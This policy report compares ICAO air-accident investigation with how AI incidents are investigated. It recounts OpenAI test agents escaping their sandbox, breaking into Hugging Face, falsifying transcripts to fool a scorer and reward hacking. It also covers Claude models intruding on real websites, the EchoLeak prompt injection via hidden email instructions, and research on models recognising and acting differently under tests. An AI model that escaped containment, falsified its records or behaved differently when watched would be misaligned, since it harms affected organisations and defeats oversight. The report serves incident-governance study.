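| 3. State system and functions | Agencies with clear duties, enough staff and enough money | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | Minimum qualifications, with initial and later training | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Written procedures, equipment, transport and safety information | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing and approval | Checks on people and companies before they may operate | 74.0% |
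| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections after approval | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | A process for fixing known problems on time, by enforcement if necessary | 57.1% |

The first five concern what a state has set up, and the last three how the state uses it. States do worst at fixing problems they already know about.

Auditors test these elements with standard *protocol questions*. The 2020 edition had 790, of which 84 covered accident investigation. One is whether the state has guidance to ensure that investigators examine operational, human and organisational factors thoroughly. If the state can't produce enough evidence, ICAO records a finding and marks the question "not satisfactory". ICAO can close the finding only after verifying that the state has corrected every fault in it.

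The *effective implementation* score is the percentage of applicable questions that the state has satisfied:

Effective implementation = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

For example, a state that satisfies 47 of the 84 questions on accident investigation scores 56%. Each question counts equally, so lacking a procedure for sending data to ICAO lowers the score as much as lacking a guarantee that investigators are independent.

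That 56% is also the latest world average that ICAO has published for accident investigation, the lowest of the eight areas it audits.

| Audit area | 2014 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness of aircraft | 74.5% | 82.5% |
| Legislation | 67.3% | 78.8% |
| Personnel licensing and training | 69.6% | 74.5% |
| Civil aviation organisation | 62.2% | 73.8% |
| Aircraft operations | 64.9% | 71.9% |
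| Air navigation services | 56.9% | 66.4% |
| Aerodromes | 60.1% | 66.4% |
| Accident and incident investigation | 53.5% | 56.1% |

Accident investigation also improved least over the decade, by 2.6 percentage points. ICAO suggests that adding investigation to the programme late may have affected the result. But ICAO added air navigation and aerodromes in the same year, and both score higher and have improved faster. Governments probably give investigation a lower priority because airlines need licences and air traffic control every day, but need investigators only when something goes wrong.

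The average across all areas reached 69% in 2025. In Asia and the Pacific, the score for accident investigation was only about 51% in March 2026, according to ICAO's *Setting the Scene*. The region's largest group of unresolved findings (2,909) concerned investigators' guidance, tools and information. Pacific island states averaged 31% across all areas, and the Cook Islands scored 4%. A summary of a 2026 investigation forum by ICAO and the European regulator concluded that the "challenge is implementation, not regulation".

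### Significant safety concerns and ICAO's limited leverage

ICAO issues a separate warning, called a *significant safety concern*, when a state lets a company or person keep using a licence or approval without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, a state might let an airline fly abroad without checking that it can maintain its aircraft. At the end of 2024, nine concerns remained unresolved in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe (ICAO, 2025).

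A poor accident investigation system would rarely trigger this warning by itself. Failing to publish a final report may leave a danger uncorrected for years, but it does not mean that an airline or pilot is operating under a defective approval.

ICAO relies mainly on publicity and help to get states to improve. Anyone can compare national scores by area in ICAO's online viewer, *USOAP Results*, and member states can see more detailed findings. States under review can delay the process. In 2025 ICAO carried out 20 audit activities, and governments got seven others postponed. It recorded 2,862 findings that year and closed 985.

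The programme also depends on China, France, the United States and several other members to lend it experts for long periods. ICAO (2025) counted 14 auditors qualified in accident investigation, for a programme that covers almost the whole world. Some scores are therefore old, and ICAO is considering a time limit on past results. An old score can mislead because states sometimes get worse. Over ten years, 50 repeat audits produced a higher score than the one before, and 39 produced a lower one, by about 15 points on average.

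### Peer review in the EU

EU states are subject to further rules and checks. Regulation 996/2010 requires each state to have a permanent investigation authority. The authority must be independent of the regulator and may not take instructions from anybody during an investigation. Unlike Annex 13, the regulation does not let a state opt out by giving notice. The authorities can delegate investigations to one another or ask one another for help, which should be free of charge as far as possible.

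The regulation also created the European Network of Civil Aviation Safety Investigation Authorities (ENCASIA), made up of the heads of the national authorities. It advises the EU on investigation policy, and the European Commission used its assessment when preparing the EU's position on Amendment 20. ENCASIA also organises peer reviews, in which investigators from other member states examine how an authority works.

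Peer reviewers do the same job as the people they review, so they may notice practical weaknesses that a checklist misses. They also have a reason to be gentle, since the authority they criticise this year may review their own next year. The regulation does not require ENCASIA to publish each country's results, so the public learns less from peer review than from ICAO's scores. ENCASIA also cannot punish an authority that ignores its advice, so the reviews help most when an authority wants to improve. The Commission can take a government to the EU's court for breaking the regulation, but an authority can follow the rules and still do mediocre work.

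### What a good score can hide

A state's overall score is a poor measure of how well it investigates accidents. With BAGAIA's help, Sierra Leone raised its overall score from 16% to 73%, above the world average. Its accident investigation score rose from 11% to 41% but remained well below average.

Even that figure mostly measures laws, staff and procedures. The Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators (ASASI, 2025) points out that none of the 84 questions requires investigators to use a method of analysis. ICAO has since expanded its guidance on human and organisational factors, but an authority could still have excellent manuals and write a weak report.

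Political cases show the limits more clearly. In March 2026 ICAO listed China among the Asia-Pacific members that scored above 75% overall, although China had published no final report on the 2022 China Eastern crash. North Korea was in the same group, and New Zealand was in the one below. These scores are not evidence that North Korea would investigate the shootdown of a foreign airliner more openly than New Zealand would.

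Iran's investigation of PS752 did not fully explain the shootdown, and the reasons had little to do with training or equipment. An auditor can check whether the law gives investigators access to military evidence, but not whether a missile commander would hand it over. Audits take place in ordinary conditions, and only after a government has made a mistake does it become clear whether it will expose it.

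A low score therefore predicts a poor investigation more reliably than a high score predicts a good one. A state without trained staff or legal powers will struggle to investigate any serious crash, whatever its intentions, while a state that has both may still hide the truth.

ICAO could learn more by examining a sample of past investigations. Auditors could check whether investigators obtained the records they requested from the police and armed forces, included other states' objections, and published a final report. Only about half of cases result in a published final report. In 2026 ICAO set up a study group to consider, among other things, how audits could focus more on outcomes. Governments might resist this change because auditors would be judging cases that embarrassed them.

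An audit of a state's capacity to investigate AI incidents could copy ICAO's questions about laws, staff and equipment, but it should give more weight to performance. Auditors would check whether the investigators were independent of AI companies, regulators and security services, and whether they could obtain logs, telemetry and access to the model. They could then stage an incident and see whether the investigators could reconstruct it. A state without its own specialists could pass by showing a working agreement with another state or a regional body. After real incidents, auditors would also count how many investigations led to a public report, paying particular attention to cases where the system belonged to the government or a leading national company.

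## How are serious AI incidents investigated now?

No government appears to have an AI investigation authority that anyone could audit. After a serious AI incident, the company that built the system usually investigates and decides whether outsiders may help. The law requires companies to report some events but rarely gives anyone else the job of finding out why they happened.

The best-documented case dates from July 2026, when about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

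### How the Hugging Face intrusion came to light

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July. OpenAI linked the alarm to the Hugging Face attack the next day and admitted its involvement on 21 July, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

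OpenAI had missed several earlier warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). In late May, one internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. OpenAI says the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand its significance. An airline would have had to report comparable near-misses.

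Three written accounts followed. Hugging Face published a 23-page post-mortem in late July, with contributions from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page technical report, prepared with outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike. The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a 91-page analysis that OpenAI had requested (Fortune, 2026).

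### What METR was allowed to investigate

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August after they noted in their drafts that data was missing. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

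The agreement of 29 July covered seven questions. Six were about the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment and any collaboration. OpenAI added a seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded questions about how training had produced the behavior, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked.

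OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which lasted until 19 July. A crash investigation on similar terms could describe how a pilot lost control but not examine the pilot's training or the airline's supervision.

OpenAI did look at training in its own report, and found that its models had increasingly cheated in complex ways during one training run and that the training had rewarded this, which may have contributed to the attack. The explanation is plausible and unflattering to the company. But METR did not see the report before publication, and checking it was outside the scope of the inquiry.

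The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They started with about 80 transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning and actions, and soon had about 285. They traced a sample of the agents' messages back to their authors and found that these transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the check and put the share at roughly 30%. It then supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300 and the coverage to just over 90%.

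The investigators needed the larger data set to work out the order of events properly and to discover that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. They would have missed this if they had stopped after the two days originally planned.

They also could not test the model mainly responsible. OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out the kind of reconstruction the NTSB did in a simulator after the EgyptAir crash.

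The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. They found that it made errors and showed poor judgement. It had also played a smaller part in the attack they were investigating. A model from another company would have been a useful check, though OpenAI would have had to give a competitor's model access to its records.

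### Who controlled the report

OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR had secured the right to describe the terms of the inquiry and to say whether the redactions mattered. METR reported that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. OpenAI also commented on several drafts between 2 and 24 August.

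Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They say this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. Admitting this makes the report more credible, but it also shows the weakness of the arrangement, because investigators who need an invitation have to consider whether companies will invite them again.

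The arrangement did have advantages. METR published 44 days after the period it studied, while air investigators aim to publish within 12 months and often miss that target. OpenAI also gave the researchers unredacted transcripts and access to nine of its staff, though no law required it to.

### Self-investigation and discovery by outsiders

Anthropic investigated a similar set of incidents itself. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, it disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment. The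 company that judged the models' reasoning had also trained them and set up the tests.

A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic took a strong corrective step without waiting for a regulator, but the people affected had no say in how quickly they were told.

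Outsiders have found other cases, including one involving Claude that UK government testers reported. Companies cannot rely on automatic monitoring to catch everything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

If nobody publishes an investigation, the public record may consist only of news stories. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection inspired by aviation. The database relies mainly on media reports, which critics say contain too little technical detail to help developers avoid repeating a mistake. In 2023, its editors began recording official responses from developers and deployers, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one.

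One exception was a fatal collision between a self-driving car and a pedestrian, on which official investigators published detailed reports. A researcher used these and other accounts to identify 24 sources of risk. The case suggests that adding investigators for AI incidents should take priority over building more databases.

### What companies must report

The main laws in California and the EU set out when companies must report an incident. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds details for the most capable general-purpose models.

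| | Events covered | Deadline and recipient | Who must investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No independent inquiry required |
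| EU AI Act, Article 73, on high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for most other cases, to national authorities | The provider |
| EU code of practice, on the most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach, to the EU's AI Office | The provider, which must include an analysis of the root cause |

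New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of a safety incident. An earlier version tied the definition to critical harm, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage.

Of California's four categories, only deception can apply before anyone suffers harm. It requires a material increase in catastrophic risk and excludes deception in a test designed to produce it. Those conditions leave much open to dispute. The OpenAI agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions, but METR found that they did so mainly to fool an automated scorer.

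The Hugging Face incident was one of the most serious AI incidents to date. But California officials said it did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent external investigation, which left the search for causes to the company. The rules also do not require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

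Kara recommends seven changes:

- extend mandatory reporting to near-misses;
- include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses;
- make it easier to identify which agent was responsible;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- pilot a safe harbour for early and candid reports;
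- make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The third would change current practice most, because the company would no longer decide whether to admit investigators. The fourth would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know for several days whose agents had attacked it.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of leading AI developers, disagrees with Kara about near-misses. It argues that voluntary information-sharing is generally a better way to bring lower-risk incidents and early warnings to light. It has a point about volume, since a regulator that received every odd result from every test would struggle to find the important ones. But under a voluntary system, companies choose what to share and may leave out the most embarrassing cases.

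Aviation suggests a compromise in which near-misses that could easily have become disasters must be reported and investigated, while reporting minor events is voluntary. An agent that gains unauthorised internet access during a hacking test would be a good candidate for compulsory reporting. But a reporting duty might not have exposed OpenAI's problem in May, because the people who saw the behaviour and the people responsible for security had not combined what they knew.

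### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some outside assessors longer-term access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Outside testers usually saw a model only shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so even excellent tests of the finished product could not have caught it. Apollo evaluates AI models and hoped to do this work itself, so it stood to benefit, but its argument about timing is sound.

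Anthropic was the first AI company to offer outside evaluators employee-like access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced this access for a team from METR and compared the team's role to that of resident bank examiners. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the team's reports.

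This was an improvement on METR's earlier terms. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked its publication, but made no redactions.

Under the new terms, METR saw more evidence but could publish less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. The concern is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they cannot check its reasoning. Air investigators also keep cockpit recordings private, but their final reports are supposed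 to include the facts behind each finding.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which check for behavior such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;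 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Assessors who already know a company's systems could start work within hours of an incident, instead of spending the first days learning how its data fit together. But they would not always be the right people to lead the investigation, because if a safeguard they had found adequate failed, they would be investigating their own mistake. Aviation separates investigators from regulators for the same reason. Embedded assessors would be better as expert witnesses to an outside inquiry, just as a manufacturer's engineers advise investigators after a crash.

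### How current practice compares with Annex 13

METR's investigation is the closest AI has come to an independent accident inquiry. The table compares it with what Annex 13 requires after an airliner crash.

| | Annex 13 | METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to investigate | The State of Occurrence must investigate or delegate | OpenAI chose to invite METR and Redwood |
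| Scope | Immediate causes and underlying organisational failures | Seven questions about an 18-day period |
| Evidence | Investigators have unrestricted access | OpenAI supplied data on request |
| Role of the company that built the system | Advises investigators and may comment on the draft | Agreed the scope, supplied the evidence and the analysis software, commented on drafts and could redact |
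| Publication | The lead state must publish a final report, if possible within 12 months | METR published within seven weeks, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Follow-up | States must respond to safety recommendations within 90 days | OpenAI's planned fixes were outside the scope |

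## How do AI emergencies differ from air crashes?

METR's inquiry fell short of Annex 13 largely because it had no legal backing, which governments could provide by passing a law. Other obstacles come from the technology and from the states that compete over it. Time and investment could reduce the differences between AI and aviation in knowledge, expertise, timing and testing. Rivalry and secrecy are political obstacles that even excellent investigators would face.

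### One fault in every copy

In October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Every other 737 MAX had the same software. In March 2019, while Indonesia was still investigating, a second one crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. Regulators then grounded the 737 MAX worldwide.

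As with aircraft, the same fault can exist in many countries, because every copy of an AI model has the same weights. A flaw that causes harm at a bank in Brazil may also be present at a hospital in South Korea, though different instructions and tools may keep it hidden there. States that have suffered no harm therefore need the findings too, which is a good reason to share an investigation.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* groups the most advanced AI with aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research as "security-critical" sectors, in which the worst events could kill thousands of people within months. It argues that the incident rules in the other three sectors are promising templates for AI, although it accepted in March 2025 that AI systems probably did not yet pose such threats. The possible scale of harm is a good reason to require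 incident reports, but it does not show that air investigators' methods would work on an AI model.

### A young science of causes

After a crash, investigators can compare the wreckage with a certified design, and they know from decades of research what a fatigue crack looks like. AI investigators have much less to rely on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the main gaps in evidence to the difficulty of reliably evaluating what AI systems can do and how they fail. It adds that some problems may appear only in real use.

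Even an AI system's developer can struggle to explain why it failed. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the cause was not obvious to OpenAI, which suggested that several training changes, which had each looked beneficial, might have done harm in combination.

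Ezell and colleagues think investigators can still borrow from aviation. One aviation method traces an accident from a person's unsafe act back through working conditions and supervision to decisions by the organisation. In their version for AI agents, investigators look for three kinds of cause: system factors, such as training data; contextual factors, such as the tools an agent could use; and "cognitive errors", such as misreading an instruction. They use the last term for observable mistakes, without assuming that the agent thinks like a person.

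They tried the method on EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public information was enough to suggest possible causes of all three kinds. To confirm them, investigators would have needed activity logs, the model's reasoning and Microsoft's records of its defences. Part of the difficulty in explaining AI failures is therefore a lack of evidence, which a law could make companies provide, rather than a gap in the science.

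Aviation also had to learn why aircraft fail. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight within three months. The second broke up about two weeks after Comets returned to service, before anyone knew why the first had crashed. Engineers identified metal fatigue as the cause by repeatedly pressurising a fuselage in a water tank until it failed. Certification doesn't guarantee safety either, since the American regulator had certified the 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes. AI research could mature similarly, but developers replace models much faster than airlines replace aircraft, so some lessons will go out of date sooner.

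### Experts who work for the developer

An investigator's conclusions depend heavily on their access to the AI system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer can inspect the model's weights and training data for signs of tampering. The firm can study the assistant's logs and instructions but not the inside of the model. An outside regulator may see only the inputs and outputs, so its findings are the least certain. The developer is therefore best placed to investigate, but it may also have the most to lose from the findings.

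Air crash investigators can limit Boeing's engineers to an advisory role partly because many other people understand aircraft, including airline mechanics, pilots, regulators and investigators with their own laboratories. Far fewer people outside the leading AI companies have worked on the most capable models. Engineers from a competing developer would have the right skills, but they would also benefit most from any secrets they saw.

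Governments can pay for training and salaries, but they also need to secure access. After the Hugging Face incident, METR said that independent researchers would need deep access to find root causes, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers prepare to provide access through on-site programmes or special connections to the model. They cite the British and American government institutes that tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Those tests were collaborative, so they show that outsiders can do such work when the company agrees. A country could make access compulsory for developers on its own territory, but not for those abroad.

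### Emergencies that continue during the investigation

By the time investigators reach a crash site, the aircraft can do no more harm. An AI emergency may have no single location and no clear end. Copies of the model may still be running, or an attacker may still be using them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists two unresolved questions, which are when an incident begins and ends and whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. Officials would need to answer these before they could set even a simple deadline, such as 30 days for a preliminary report.

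Containment can also hinder the investigation, as it did when OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Routine updates can hinder it too. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that providers sometimes update models without announcing it, so someone who repeats a test a week later may be testing a different system.

Aviation faces a milder version of this problem, because after a crash other aircraft of the same type may still be dangerous. Investigators can recommend urgent action before their final report, but early action can be too weak. After the first 737 MAX crash, the American regulator ordered new instructions for pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, and a second one crashed.

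*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes that AI companies notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident. The government would coordinate containment if necessary, then look for the cause and require other developers to fix the same weakness. METR would also split up the investigation. According to The Decoder, it said a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

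These procedures are sensible, and states could agree on them before an emergency. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers much faster than regulators around the world can ground a fleet. But if the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies.

### A system that may recognise a test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as Anthropic's blackmail experiment suggested, and models have become good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), models read transcripts and estimated whether each came from a test or from real use. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, the four open models would rate the test as more test-like about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

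A model can also detect that it is being tested without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the internal activity of six open models with what they wrote. The internal activity distinguished tests from real conversations better than chance, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign that the model had detected a test. If a model never mentions a test, investigators therefore can't assume it failed to detect one. The paper also describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess an advanced model because it said so often that it was being tested.

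It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. In hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. It may have been more careful when it suspected a test, or the most obvious hazards may have looked the most like tests. The researchers saw no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but it poured anyway because it concluded that the test "probably wants the pour done".

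Other experiments have also produced conflicting results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most a small effect on open models' answers. A reconstruction is still useful evidence, but investigators should be cautious if the model behaves well in it.

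An AI model may behave differently if it recognises that investigators are testing it. They can partly avoid this problem by relying on records from the original event, as long as nobody has altered them. They may also be able to adjust the model so that it behaves in tests as it does with real users. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then removed the difference by changing the model's internal activity. Investigators would need access to a model's internals to use this method, and it may not work as well on models that weren't built for the experiment.

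Air investigators have had to correct for what pilots in a simulation know in advance. In 2009 an Airbus hit birds after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost thrust in both engines, and its captain landed on the Hudson River. In simulations, pilots who knew what was coming could turn back at once, and some reached a runway. When investigators added 35 seconds for the crew to assess the situation and decide what to do, the simulated aircraft did not reach a runway. Investigators could estimate that delay because they understood how pilots react, but AI researchers don't yet have an equivalent correction for models.

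This difference could grow. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, concludes that current oversight methods largely work but depend on conditions that are likely to weaken. For example, developers may adopt designs in which models reason internally instead of in readable text. Governments and companies may have to invest in new methods just to keep investigations as reliable as they are now.

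### Rivalry over the systems themselves

Rival states usually have a reason to investigate air crashes together, because they fly each other's citizens on the same few types of aircraft. Chinese airlines operate hundreds of Boeings, so finding a defect in one makes both Chinese and American passengers safer. Better investigative methods would not give rival states a similar reason to work together on AI emergencies.

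The United States and China are competing over AI itself. A government might use a finding against a rival's model to keep that model out of other markets, or it could keep quiet about a flaw and exploit it. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, and that China called the accusation groundless. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger". George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem, though he still expected cooperation on some common interests.

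*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that rivals have often worked together on risks that neither could manage alone. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. An AI agent that spreads across borders could create a similar shared interest.

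The two governments have already acted on that interest in a limited way. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had told Lim and Kok that such a mechanism requires the two sides to recognise shared vulnerabilities but does not require them to trust each other first. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

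Sun's argument is convincing for warnings, which require little from the sender and can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it is weaker for investigations. The nuclear precedent also supports investigations less well, because the United States chose what to share and did not have to let Soviet engineers examine an American weapon.

### What an investigator might learn

An engineer can't learn to build a Boeing aircraft by examining a broken part, but an investigator who copied an AI model's weights would have the whole product. Even a description of how the developer trained the model could save a competitor months of work.

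Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks when rivals cooperate on AI safety. Cooperation could make AI more capable in general, help the rival catch up, reveal national secrets, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. An investigation could create most of these risks at once. For example, foreign investigators might need to learn how to shut down a power grid to work out how an AI agent did it.

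Investigators of shootdowns already deal with military secrets, and some have produced useful findings without access to most of them. Dutch investigators identified the missile that hit MH17 from fragments and damage to the plane, without Russia's launch records. AI investigators would find this harder, because an AI system may leave little physical evidence outside its owner's computers. Models with published weights would be easier to investigate because any state can examine them without asking the developer, although the training data may still be secret.

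States can also agree in advance on how much an inspector may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Investigators of an AI incident could run agreed tests at the developer's site and leave with the results but not the weights. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols, including standards for AI incidents, easier for rivals to cooperate on than joint evaluations, because writing a standard need not reveal anything private. But limits on inspection did not keep the United States and Russia in Open Skies once relations had broken down. The United States left in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021.

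Technology cannot currently make up for a government's refusal to cooperate. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI systems while they run. Most build on technology already in commercial use, but Ansari rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system and wants to evade them. If such a state were the suspect, foreign investigators would depend on its cooperation for much of their evidence, as they did after Iran shot down PS752.

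## Which states should have a right to investigate an AI incident?

Annex 13 sets out which governments may join the investigation of a plane crash. AI incidents have no equivalent rules, so a government has to rely on whatever power it already has over the companies involved.

In October 2026 the EU's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins that summer. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. By contrast, a government does not have to ask a foreign company whether an airliner has crashed on its territory.

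The EU was acting as a regulator and could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Stanciuc reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January, though the European Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. The EU's power may not cover the break-ins, because the AI Act exempts research and legal experts question whether it applies to incidents during testing.

### Matching aviation's roles to AI

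The table matches the roles in Annex 13 to the states involved in an AI incident. This mapping is original to this report.

| Role in aviation | Closest match in AI | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| State of Design and State of Manufacture | Developer state | Another company may have altered the model since |
| State of the Operator | Deployer state | Several companies may build on one another's services |
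| State of Occurrence | Affected state or host state | The harm and the computers may be in different countries |
| State of Registry | None | Models have no nationality |

The logs of an AI incident may be in the host state while the victims are elsewhere, whereas the wreckage and victims of a crash are usually in one place. The affected state is the better match for the State of Occurrence, because its public has the strongest claim to an explanation. The host state is more like a country whose air traffic controllers guided the flight. Such a country must share what it knows without waiting for a request.

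Under the Chicago Convention, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it, and two states cannot register it at once. The State of Registry can therefore take charge when an aircraft crashes in the open ocean. Governments could create a similar fallback by registering AI models, but developers might then register their models in the state with the weakest investigators.

Other suppliers may matter too. *Physical AI* (2026), which covers AI in robots and other machines, says investigators should be able to trace an event to whoever was responsible for the model, the hardware, their integration and any later changes. In aviation, a note in BEA's published text of Annex 13 already allows the state where an engine or another major component was designed to ask to take part in an investigation.

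### An invented case in five countries

Suppose a company in Country A builds a model and runs it in data centres in Country B. A software firm in Country C uses the model in an agent that schedules surgeries and orders medicines for hospitals. The agent cancels hundreds of surgeries and locks staff out of patient records at 40 hospitals in Country D and six in Country E. Patients die in both countries. The cause could be an update from A, tampering in B or a bad setting in C.

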